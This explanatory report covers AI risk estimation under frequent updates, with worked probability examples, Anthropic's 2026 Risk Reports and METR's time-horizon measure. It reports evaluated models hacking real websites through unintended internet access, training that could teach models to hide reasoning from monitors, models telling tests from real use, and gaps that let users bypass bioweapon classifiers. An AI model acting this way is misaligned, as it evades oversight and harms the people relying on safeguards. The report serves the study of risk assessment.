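# Reporting uncertainty in AI risk estimates when systems are updated often

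## What a risk estimate is and why updates make it hard to keep current

A risk estimate states how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It can be a number, such as a yearly loss in dollars, or a word such as "low". Nuclear regulators, insurers and aircraft makers have relied on such estimates for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now produce them too, mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over a system. The European Union's AI Act, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the commitments that 16 developers signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 all call for risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these texts largely leave the method open and that researchers do not agree on the best one.

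AI systems also change quickly. A developer may replace the model, give it new tools or loosen a filter within weeks of publishing an estimate. Developers and regulators therefore need to know how to revise an estimate when the system or the evidence changes. They also need to know when a change is material, meaning large enough that the earlier estimate, or the decision based on it, no longer holds. Finally, they need to know what a developer should record so that someone outside the company can check these judgments.

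### Expected harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product safety standards are based, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They set aside the ISO 31000 definition, the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, because it concerns the organisation's own fortunes more than harm to society.

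Expected harm combines probability and severity into one figure, the average harm over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Someone who has a 2% chance of losing a $1,000 bicycle to theft this year has an expected loss of $20. The actual loss will be either $1,000 or nothing, but $20 is a fair figure to compare with the price of a lock.

AI misuse involves a longer chain of events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each scenario into three kinds of input: how often someone starts a sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and how much harm follows. Suppose criminals attempt an AI-assisted fraud 200 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year.

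The figures in that example are invented, but they help explain why a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, is not yet a risk estimate. A test score is evidence mostly about the 5%. The number of criminals who try and the amount their victims lose depend on conditions outside the laboratory. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts at AI risk estimation mostly stop at measuring capabilities, which are only inputs to a risk model.

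Good data exist for few of these inputs. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend coarse bands, for instance one order of magnitude wide, over precise probabilities. An assessor would write "between one in 1,000 and one in 100" instead of 0.4%. A word such as "low" is even coarser, and unless the developer states which probabilities it covers, nobody can tell whether "low" in March and "low" in September mean the same thing.

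### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total harm expected from a system, and marginal risk is the harm it adds compared with a stated baseline. If a driver trades an old car for one with better brakes, the new car's absolute risk is all the crash harm expected from driving it. Its marginal risk is negative compared with the old car but positive compared with taking the train.

The case for marginal risk is clearest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model only repeats what cheap tools already do, it adds minimal harm, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), though a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase as an amount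 of harm rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing a baseline is harder. It could be a world without current AI systems, one with only competitors' systems, or one that includes the developer's own earlier systems. Frequent updates make this choice matter more. If each of ten successive versions adds $2 million of expected yearly harm, and the developer compares each version only with the one before, it can truthfully report a small marginal risk ten times while the absolute risk grows by $20 million a year. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk in this way. Competitors' systems can also serve as the shifting baseline. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets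 the company cite marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a deployment, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Lack of knowledge and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more evidence can reduce it. For example, a traveller who does not know whether the bus runs on Sundays can check the timetable. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as with the next throw of a fair die, and remains however much evidence we gather.

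Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), and developers do not build models from parts whose function they understand. Testing can therefore reduce this uncertainty a good deal. But an update, meaning any change to a system in use, can bring some of it back, because earlier tests examined the system before it changed.

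### What can change between two assessments

The most visible change is a new model. The Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* (2026), in *The AI Race Speeds Up*, counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to November 18, 12 of them on or after October 7. Anthropic's *Release notes* list 11 model launches between February 5 and October 7, about one every three and a half weeks. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on November 17.

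These counts overstate how often the underlying technology advances, because many launches repackage an existing flagship model in a cheaper or more specialised form (Mark Sullivan, *Why Do AI Model Releases Keep Coming?*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). A model can also change while its name stays the same, which is easier to miss. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list such changes to GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16 and GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, and describe them all as improvements to style, tone or quality.

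An update with a modest purpose can have a larger effect. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week of releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

Developers also change the system around the model. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, and by mistake also lowered the "Extended" setting, which it restored on February 4. For those 25 days, people who chose "Extended" got less reasoning than the company intended, and any test run at the old level measured a somewhat stronger system than the one in use. On January 22, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of every conversation. Changes to tools matter at least as much.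 On March 23, Anthropic gave some paying users a preview of Claude operating their computers, and on July 7 it enabled Claude to send email and create files through Microsoft 365.

Safeguards, the measures that reduce harm from a model, can change while the model stays fixed. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which both ran on the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detected requests about areas such as cybersecurity and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of these restrictions in Mythos 5, which was open only to selected organisations, so the same model needed two risk estimates. The Fable 5 estimate depended on classifiers that Anthropic had tuned to be overcautious and had said it would refine after launch.

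Who uses a system and how people attack it also change. Data from the software company Vercel, reported in TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), put the half-life of a model among its customers at about six weeks. Access can change even faster. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its launch, and restored it on July 1, following a dispute with the US government over export controls. Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use what they learned from the first 100 failed attempts to design the next. An analyst who treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

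Lastly, the evidence can change while everything else stays the same. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on all kinds of requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Someone who knew only the bounty result should have trusted the safeguards more than someone who knew both results, even though the system was the same.

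A developer that reassesses risk only when it releases something will miss changes in attackers and in evidence. The experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper favoured revising a risk model when its evidence or assumptions change, not only on a fixed schedule. Practice lagged behind this at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that, among the developers it covered, only Meta committed to looking for new risks after deployment or to updating its risk models with what it found.

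### Revising an estimate with Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a belief about a system using new evidence. The analyst starts with a probability (the prior), estimates how likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false, and calculates a revised probability (the posterior). A system update is different because it changes the system itself.

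Suppose experts put the chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack unaided at 10%. The developer runs a test that a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one passes, by luck or a loophole, 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect 100 to be capable, and 80 of those to pass. We would also expect 90 of the 900 incapable models to pass. Capable models therefore account for 80 of the 170 passes, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 47%. Of the 830 models that fail, 20 are capable, so a failure lowers the probability to about 2.4%.

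If a capable model would cause $50 million of expected yearly harm and an incapable one none, the estimate of expected harm starts at $5 million. It rises to about $23.5 million after a pass and falls to about $1.2 million after a failure, even though the model has not changed.

A failed test is less reassuring if the test didn't bring out the model's full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. If poor testing means that capable models pass only half the time, a model that fails still has a 50/860, or 5.8%, probability of being capable, more than twice the earlier figure. This is a practical concern because *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

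Suppose the developer adds a tool after a test in which the system failed to show the capability. The old posterior of 2.4% can be the starting point, but it has to be adjusted for the change. If experts see a one-in-ten chance that the tool makes an incapable system capable, the new probability is 0.024 + 0.976 × 0.1, or about 12%. This small update more than cancels the reassurance from the test, so the developer needs to test again. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated probabilities from experts, and with rare events there are few outcomes to check them against.

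### Why a wider range matters in itself

Harm estimates are often skewed, with most outcomes moderate and a few enormous. Analysts often describe such quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. By a best guess, people usually mean the median, the value with half the outcomes on either side. The mean is the expected harm, and a long tail of bad outcomes pulls it well above the median.

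An estimate might have a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million, meaning that only one outcome in 20 exceeds $100 million. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is σ = ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40, because the 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), which gives just under $27 million.

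Then an update arrives that nobody fully understands. Experts keep their best guess at $10 million but now put the 95th percentile at $200 million, 20 times the median. This raises σ to about 1.82, and the mean, or expected harm, almost doubles to a little over $52 million. The 90% interval, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, widens from $1–100 million to $0.5–200 million. The worst 5% of outcomes now account for about 57% of the expected harm, up from about 40%.

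A regulator with a limit of $40 million on expected harm would accept the system before the update and reject it afterwards, but one who saw only the medians would see no change. Conversely, evidence that rules out the worst outcomes lowers expected harm even if the best guess stays the same, which gives a developer a reason to pay for better tests. The exact figures depend on the assumption of a lognormal distribution, and an analyst with few data about extreme harms may not be able to justify that choice over a distribution with a heavier or lighter tail.

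Sensitivity analysis addresses this kind of doubt by testing how much the answer would change if an input or assumption were wrong, and whether any plausible error would change the decision. In the example above, doubling the median while keeping the 95th percentile at ten times the median gives a mean of about $53 million. Doubling that ratio and leaving the median alone gives almost the same mean. The tail therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the best guess. Models with dozens of inputs, like those for cyber risk, need more systematic methods to find which inputs matter.

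## Anthropic's Risk Reports of 2026: an estimate revised forwards and backwards

In 2026 Anthropic published two reports that rate the catastrophic risk from all of its AI systems together, one in February and one on August 14. Most of the ratings rose from "very low" to "low". In August the company also retroactively raised one of its February ratings. Both the systems and the company's knowledge of them had changed between the reports, so readers have to separate these two causes to tell whether the systems became more dangerous.

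### A report every three to six months

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that it has revised four times since version 3.0 introduced the reports on February 24. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, plus any internal model that could pose significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also reviews its previous report and explains where its practice departed from what that report described.

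At the pace described earlier, about one release every three and a half weeks, there can be seven launches in six months, so the policy has rules for updates between reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research. Version 3.3 of the policy refined these rules in May (Anthropic, 2026). The company had already published one such analysis on April 7, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to certain customers.

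Both rules depend on the word "significantly", and Anthropic decides when it applies. A series of small updates, none significant alone, can wait for the next full report.

Anthropic's earlier policy relied more on fixed triggers. The first version, from 2023, required the company to repeat its capability evaluations every three months and to design them with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give warning before a larger model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic later gave up both rules. It finished one round of tests three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out the models' full ability, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the buffer, and it admitted that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence.

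Version 3 went further and dropped most of the fixed links between a test result and a required safeguard. Anthropic explained that it could not say in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so it now asks for "a strong argument" that risk is contained. It also gave up its promise to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever competitors do, on the ground that a lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. An outsider can easily check whether a company tested every three months. Checking whether a model is "significantly more capable" takes access to the model, so the new scheme needs outside reviewers more than the old one did. (The EU code, described later, combines calendar dates with events.)

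Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It had not used that power on the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important.

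### The ratings side by side

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sorted catastrophic risk into four threats. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed three, because the company had merged its two categories of chemical and biological weapons.

| Threat | February rating | August rating | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (February: "sabotage") | Very low but not negligible | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests, and greater uncertainty |
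| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Faster research with AI help, and saturated tests |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. Novel weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible | A missing filter, and the chance of similar gaps |

The two columns cover quite different systems. In February Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. In August it focused on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger internal model that it has no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic had not yet run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

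The definition of one threat, "sabotage", also changed. In February it included harm that a model caused inadvertently, such as an innocent mistake that altered the results of safety research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August category left out honest mistakes and sloppy code. A narrower category should carry less risk, all else equal, so the move from "very low" to "low" probably understates how far Anthropic's view had shifted.

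### Misalignment: the same words for stronger models

A model is misaligned, roughly, when something in its processing leads it towards actions that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic worries most about models it uses heavily inside the company, because they could undermine safety research or tamper with the training of their successors.

For almost a year the company described this risk in nearly the same words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put it at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of that summer. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 put it at "very low but not negligible". The April analysis of Mythos Preview, which was a much larger step up in capability than most new models, put it at "very low, but higher than for"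 earlier models. The company thus kept the label "very low" while acknowledging that the risk had risen.

The system card Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rated the risk "very low" in its body but, by mistake, "low" in its summary. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, about two weeks after the launch. Seven weeks later, it deliberately raised the rating to "low". With a numerical estimate, readers could have seen whether the two ratings stood for different amounts of risk or for the same amount loosely described.

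In February Anthropic supported its "very low" estimate partly by arguing that earlier models had been widely used, and that someone would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been steadily pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic acknowledged that this argument holds only if the earlier model was trained similarly to the new one and is not dramatically less capable, and that it fails for a model that hides its aims to avoid getting caught. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used similar evidence when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March. It counted the weeks of public use without a major incident in favour of the low rating (METR, 2026).

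The more likely an incident would be to come to light, the more a period without one should lower the estimated risk. Suppose experts estimate a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a model with that tendency has a 50% chance of causing a visible incident within six weeks. Out of 1,000 models with this 2% risk, 20 would be dangerous, and 10 of those would cause no visible incident in that time, along with the 980 safe ones. Six weeks without one would therefore lower the probability from 2% to about 1%. If the company would notice only one dangerous model in ten, 18 of the 20 would go unnoticed, and the probability would fall only to 1.8%.

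By August Anthropic had reason to doubt its ability to notice problems in its own training and evaluations. It had discovered 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the open internet, including three in which a model hacked real websites. According to thezvi, the company found these cases only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. It also learned that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Such training can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and Anthropic's monitoring depends on reading that reasoning. The company acknowledged that it had previously believed it had removed almost all of these errors, and had then found more.

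Anthropic attributed the higher August rating to the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had chosen "low" because of increased uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the choice, and an instance of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to check the draft against internal messages, documents and code, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

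Greater uncertainty alone can justify a higher risk rating when possible harms are skewed, because it raises expected harm. In the lognormal example in the previous section, expected harm almost doubled when the range widened around an unchanged best guess. A company that kept its rating at "very low" after learning that its monitoring had missed serious incidents would have been reporting only its best guess.

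thezvi thinks the adjustment was too small and would lean towards "medium". He also found a flaw in the logic. One of Anthropic's own claims put the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone poisoning the training data, at "low". The overall risk includes that part and cannot be smaller than it, so "very low" was never available as a total.

Three METR staff members then reviewed the section externally (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. According to the summary in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review can test whether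 the conclusions follow from the evidence in the report, but it cannot uncover evidence that the company left out or never found.

### Automated research: right answer, weak evidence

If AI could do most of the work of AI researchers, it might improve much faster than society or safety research could adapt. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", partly because a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was far from replacing them.

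In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the rating. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument focused on full automation and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

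METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, namely its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone. Evidence from months of use does little to help a regulator who must judge a system at its release, and METR asked Anthropic to report indicators that change earlier.

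Anthropic found by August that its most concrete task-based tests, which had been the best early indicators, had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements (the section on METR's time horizons explains why). It therefore lowered its confidence in its own assessment, according to Benzinga (2026). By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and Anthropic judged that this had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

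One newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The company had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably, which lowers that model's score more than the others', so part of Model 2's lead may come from the choice of tasks. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite this advantage.

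The threshold is more precise than the rating. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The earlier rate means both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

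Under this rule, doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, so their effective scale grows ninefold. Because these gains multiply, two such years in one would increase effective scale 81 times (9 × 9), rather than 18 times. This is a much larger change than doubling the productivity of researchers, which may leave other limits on progress in place. Even so, Anthropic treats a doubled rate of progress as an early warning. The scenario it fears most involves effective scale growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year.

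By November the company was near or past that warning line, depending on the date and the question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5 with far more access than its May review, agreed that the models of July 15 posed low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a parallel 11-week investigation, METR estimated that scores on an index of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). One of Anthropic's system cards had earlier estimated about 1.7. The newer figure was higher because it included recent unreleased models, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

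On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The policy permits this because it refers to progress that the company observes "or expects".

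When models change every few weeks, a decision based on future models has the advantage of not having to wait for tests to catch up. However, it does not settle whether any current model has crossed the threshold, which matters because outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. In early November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also promised to publish the company's own analysis of its speed of progress and its position under the policy "in the coming weeks", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

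### The missing filter

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released its stronger models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. In 2026 it discovered that the classifiers had never run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and grade their answers. The gap lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to models without the classifiers, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

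The problem arose because traffic from the platforms mistakenly carried a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had no alerts that could have revealed it. The hiring process also offered little protection. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. It wrote that someone with harmful intent could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

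After finding the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people had sent during those 11 months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model. Staff read those 62 transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

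The sample of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems. The 30 transcripts were chosen at random from 378 red-teaming transcripts, and all were clean, but at 95% confidence up to about 9% of the whole group, or some 34 transcripts, could still be concerning. Red-teaming is also the job in which an attacker could most easily have asked dangerous questions without standing out. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's own footnote includes a red-teaming role as a way in. Reading all 378 transcripts would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

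Anthropic learned of a second failure in April 2026 from an outsider's tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of finding out.

Anthropic's February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a route to harm. In August the company therefore corrected that report, raising its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". Listing the ratings for chemical and biological weapons by date shows the effect of the correction.

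| Date of the risk | As judged in February | As judged in August |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| August | (none) | Low but not negligible |

The first row shows only a change in knowledge, since both ratings describe the same models, filter and gap as they were in February. The last column shows the effect of changes to the systems between the two dates. The rating there hardly moves, although Anthropic had closed the gap, which lowers risk, and had released stronger models, which raises it. Comparing only the two published reports, as the French site Clubic did in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), shows a rise from "very low" to "low but not negligible", but nearly all of that rise came from learning that the February estimate had been wrong.

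The August rating did not fall back to "very low" once the filter was working, because Anthropic thought the discovery raised the chance that it had other gaps of this kind and had not yet found them. A mistake of this size shows that the company's methods for finding mistakes are weaker than it thought, and closing one gap does not repair those methods. The mistake also limits what tests of safeguards can establish. The bug bounty for Fable 5, for example, tested a filter that was switched on, so its results don't cover traffic that never reaches the filter. If someone did get past Anthropic's classifiers, thezvi suggests, there is a good chance that they went around them in this way instead of persuading a model to ignore them.

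Correcting an old estimate can also bring a company bad publicity. Headlines about 133 million unfiltered conversations followed Anthropic's correction to its February report, and the company would have avoided them if it had never rechecked the report. The policy requires Anthropic to review past reports, but no rule specifies how large an error must be before the company restates a rating.

### Words or numbers

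Anthropic has never published a definition of "low" or "very low" for these threats. The February report used the terms loosely. Its summary table gave sabotage, automated research and non-novel weapons a form of "very low" rating, but the next paragraph described the risk from every priority threat as "low". The phrase "low, with substantial uncertainty" gives both a level and a degree of confidence, while "very low but not negligible" seems to give a level twice.

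There is still a reasonable case for describing the risk in words. Nobody has seen a catastrophe of the kind these reports concern, so a figure such as 0.3% would look like a measurement but rest almost entirely on judgement. Some of the evidence, such as how a model behaves when it appears to recognise a test, has no obvious numerical form. Readers can also criticise a verbal argument step by step, as METR and thezvi both did.

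In its August argument on misalignment, Anthropic describes the inputs to its risk estimate in phrases that readers can interpret differently. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each type, it multiplies how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause and what share of the harm its safeguards would fail to prevent, then adds up the results. It considers unknown widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and its harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% probability with 30% of the harm getting through, and another a 5% probability with 50% getting through. The first product is 0.3% and the second is 2.5%, about eight times as large.

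For novel biological weapons, Anthropic did use numbers. The August report put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the high figures gives 0.2% per group, and multiplying the low ones gives 0.0005%. Ten such groups would give the overall range the company cited, from one in 50 to one in 20,000 per decade. These figures describe the threat itself, and the report then turns to how much Anthropic's models add to it.

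The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 would imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure were $200 billion, for illustration, the high end of the range would correspond to about $40 billion a year and the low end to about $100 million. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would treat these amounts very differently, yet both probabilities might reasonably be called "low".

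Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree. thezvi could call the 5–20% figure for use far too low and ask how many groups the company had in mind, but he could respond to the word "low" only by saying that he would have chosen a higher rating. METR's estimate of 1.9 is useful in a similar way because its interval, 1.5 to 2.8, contains the policy's threshold of two. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold, which is much more informative than "uncertain". However, the interval covers only the growth of scores on one index. METR estimated that AI capabilities more broadly were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a wider interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

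A precise estimate is of limited use if the threshold moves. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. Version 3.3 of its policy changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, meaning extra ability, but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and its models do seem poor at the strategic judgement that developing such weapons needs. But thezvi objects that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. He expects developers will tend to move a threshold when a model technically crosses it without seeming dangerous, and he wants a much higher bar for changing a threshold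 while a decision under it is pending.

In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities. Readers had noted that the earlier text could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic revised the wording again before the August report, and in November it declared the reworded threshold met.

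## METR's time horizons: wide intervals and a changing measure

Anthropic's best early tests of automated research had begun to saturate by August 2026. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's reports, has had the same problem with the time horizon, its best-known measure of AI capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete half the time. METR publishes each estimate with an interval. It has also recalculated old estimates after changing its method, which shows how far an estimate can move for the same model.

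### From human working time to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because benchmarks saturate quickly and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Human working time provides a common unit for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to finish most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates. Each model then attempts every task,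 usually six to eight times, inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The formula that METR (2026) uses simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most likely. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

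The same curve gives time horizons at other success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only about 70 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure may matter most for an attacker who can try again after each failure, while the 80% figure would matter more for a company that lets the model work unattended.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore doesn't show that the model can do some long tasks reliably, and one of those could be dangerous.

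### How resampling produces the interval

The curve would have been different if METR had chosen other tasks. To estimate how different, METR uses a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data. Its set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each round draws the same number of families at random, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and fits a new curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the interval.

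The computer draws whole task families because a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. Twenty similar tasks therefore provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

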